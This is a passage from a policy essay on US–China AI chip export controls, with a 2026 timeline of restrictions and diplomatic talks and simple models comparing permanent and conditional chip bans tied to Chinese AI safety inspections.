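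Supporters of freer chip sales warn that buyers refused by US companies will turn to Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025, when he put the company's share of the Chinese market at about 50 percent, down from 95 percent four years earlier. That July, Lutnick argued for selling China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found the remark insulting and discouraged purchases of the H20. Huang's company would profit from the sales, and he also opposes Amodei's broader plan. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, notes that Huang dissented from the slowdown two days before the essay appeared.

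China has tried to replace American chips. AI Central reports that Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, so the controls accelerated a policy that already existed. Relaxing the controls may not reverse that policy. When the United States approved exports of the H200 chip, China had already committed to replacing such hardware, and it blocked the imports.

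Replacing American chips with Chinese ones is also slow. The Decoder cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing output will be only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026. That comparison overstates American leverage, which depends on how much of its own demand China can meet, because China needs fewer chips than Nvidia sells worldwide.

Suppose Chinese factories supply a share *f* of the computing power that Chinese companies want, and that supply and demand grow each year by factors *a* and *b*. If *a* is larger than *b*, supply catches up after

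ln(1/*f*) / ln(*a*/*b*) years.

If Chinese chipmakers now meet a quarter of domestic demand, and each year supply doubles while demand grows by half, supply catches up in about 4.8 years. If demand also doubles every year, supply never catches up. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a growing Chinese chip industry does not by itself end American leverage. That leverage could last for years if AI keeps needing more chips, or end suddenly if Beijing decided to accept the shortage.

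### The order of events from May to November 2026

If restrictions damaged talks, one might expect meetings to fail after each new rule. The main events of 2026 do not follow that pattern.

| Date | Type | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May | Talks | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree on a Board of Trade |
| 31 May | Restriction | Guidance confirms licences for data centres abroad that belong to Chinese companies |
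| 12–30 June | Restriction | Washington limits foreign access to two Claude models |
| 12–14 September | Public dispute | Amodei asks for tighter chip controls and China replies |
| 19–20 September | Talks | Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI in New York |
| 24 September | Talks | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November | Talks | Bessent describes plans to exchange testing practices |
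| 16 November | Restriction | Washington publishes the rule on rented computing |
| 19 November | Talks | The rule takes effect, and Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen on undefined guardrails |

The table shows that restrictions and talks can continue at the same time. China agreed to the dialogue 116 days after the May guidance, and Xi met Trump on the day the November rule took effect. Talks did not stop the restrictions, since the November rule came 53 days after the Washington summit.

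The dates do not show what the two governments would have agreed to without the restrictions. They might have defined the "minimum guardrails" by now, or Trump's dislike of regulation might have kept the guardrails just as vague. Publication dates are also weak evidence of motive, because officials spend months preparing a rule and might have written this one whatever happened in September. Both policies could even have a common cause, since alarm about powerful models gives Washington a reason both to restrict China and to talk to it.

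The November rule may not explain the uncertainty over the AI dialogue due that month, because a Chinese spokeswoman had already declined in October to give a date. An official statement linking the two would be better evidence than the timing. In July 2024, for example, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. China appears to have made no such statement about the AI dialogue by early December.

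### The same chip rule, with and without a way out

Suppose the United States bans sales of its best AI chips to Chinese companies. The ban could be permanent, or it could end once inspectors confirm that Chinese developers test their models before release, withhold the weights of any model that could help a novice make a pathogen, and protect unpublished weights from criminals. Both versions stop the same number of chips on the first day, so any difference in their effects must come from what China expects to happen later.

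Let *B* be what the safety measures are worth to China in themselves, *K* their cost to China, including lost business and exposed secrets, and *V* the value of the chips. China thinks it will get the chips with probability *q* if it complies and probability *x* if it does not. It gains by complying when

*V*(*q* − *x*) > *K* − *B*.

Under the permanent ban, compliance makes no difference to China's chance of getting chips, so *q* equals *x* and China adopts the measures only if they are worthwhile on their own. Under the conditional ban, suppose *V* is 6, *K* is 5 and *B* is 2. China then complies if *q* exceeds *x* by more than one-half. If China's own factories reduce the value of American chips to 4, the difference must exceed three-quarters. If *V* falls to 3 or less, no American promise can induce China to comply.

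Offering to lift the chip ban in exchange for inspections would not stop China from building its own chip industry, because China could never be sure that the ban would be lifted, or stay lifted. But the offer would give Chinese laboratories that are short of chips a reason to support inspections, whereas a permanent ban gives the whole AI industry there a reason to support Huawei.

American politics would favour a permanent ban over a conditional one. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, and the SAFE Chips Act would lock existing chip restrictions in place for 30 months, according to Tech Policy Press. If the SAFE Chips Act became law, a president could not lift the ban during that time even if China passed every inspection. A conditional ban would also have fewer supporters, because opponents of China would see a loophole and Nvidia would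 prefer sales without inspections. Voters worried about AI might support it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought that AI was developing too fast, though people who favour slower development may not favour chip sales to China.

The hardest problem is credibility, because China would have to believe both that compliance would lift the ban and that refusal would leave it in place. Recent American policy gives it little reason to believe either. Washington restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, reversed the decision in July, and later approved the faster H200. China's safety practices played no known part in these decisions. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute concludes that policy on advanced chips "has become less clear", and Chatham House thinks the reversals have also made planning difficult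 for allies. If China expects it may get the chips anyway, *x* rises and the conditional ban loses its force.

Past cases give China reason to doubt that *q* is high. In 2015 Iran accepted inspected limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors reported that it was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored the sanctions. The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to freer emigration. Congress did not repeal the condition for Russia until 2012, long after Russia had begun allowing its citizens to leave.

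The United States could make the conditional ban believable by writing the tests into law, naming a joint body to judge them, and setting a deadline for lifting the ban after a pass. A permanent ban needs none of these measures, although a later government could still reverse it.

The choice between the two bans also depends on the American aim. Someone who mainly fears that Chinese laboratories will publish dangerous models should prefer the conditional ban, but the permanent one is better for someone who fears a powerful Chinese army, because a safe Chinese model could still serve that army. Amodei fears both, which helps explain why he does not offer China chips in return for safety.

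### Ways of combining the two policies

The two governments could keep safety talks and chip disputes apart, as they mostly do now. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by ABC News, thinks Trump and Xi need only "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Separate talks let specialists exchange testing methods without waiting for a trade deal. But either leader can link the two subjects again at any time, as China did with arms control and Taiwan. American negotiators also could not offer chips in return, so they could ask only for measures China already finds worthwhile.

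Chatham House recommends combining several controls instead of relying heavily on chip restrictions. Governments would set compute thresholds, limit which queries each user can send to powerful models, and check the identity of cloud customers. Chatham House intends these controls for adversaries of the United States, but governments could apply the same checks to any unsafe customer, which would make the checks easier to share with China. Many countries would have to take part, since customers could otherwise move to the one with the weakest checks, and none of the controls would work on a model that anyone can download.

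A narrow list of dangerous items would deal with such models directly. The United States and China would agree on a few things that neither would release, starting with the weights of models that could help a novice obtain a pathogen, and would ask other countries to do the same. They could cooperate on this list while competing on everything else, as the Cold War superpowers did with reactor sales. According to Shultz, even Amodei thinks the two countries could probably agree to ban AI-assisted biological weapons. The list may also become easier for China to accept. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable even without an agreement.

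If Fedasiuk is right, China would give up little by promising not to publish, but the promise would also change less. It would still guard against a change of policy or a smaller company deciding to publish on its own. The larger weakness is that a list short enough for both governments to accept would probably leave out cyberattacks, where the evidence of spread is strongest.

Under staged relief, the United States could reward compliance by loosening its chip restrictions a little after each successful inspection, and tighten them after a violation. Renting chips suits this better than selling them, because nobody can take back a chip once it has been sold. The United States could raise the November rule's limit from about 760 H100s to 5,000 for laboratories that passed, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and lower it again if they published a dangerous model. The laboratories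 would keep any models they had already trained, so the early stages would have to be small.

China would dislike depending on computers that Washington can switch off, but renting abroad might suit Beijing better than importing the chips. AI Central reports that Beijing told companies to limit their Nvidia purchases to overseas operations, while the American terms for the H200 required the chips to stay inside China. Easing the restrictions in stages would also require the United States to loosen the rule on rented computing that it tightened in November, and to explain to Congress why Chinese laboratories had earned the relief.
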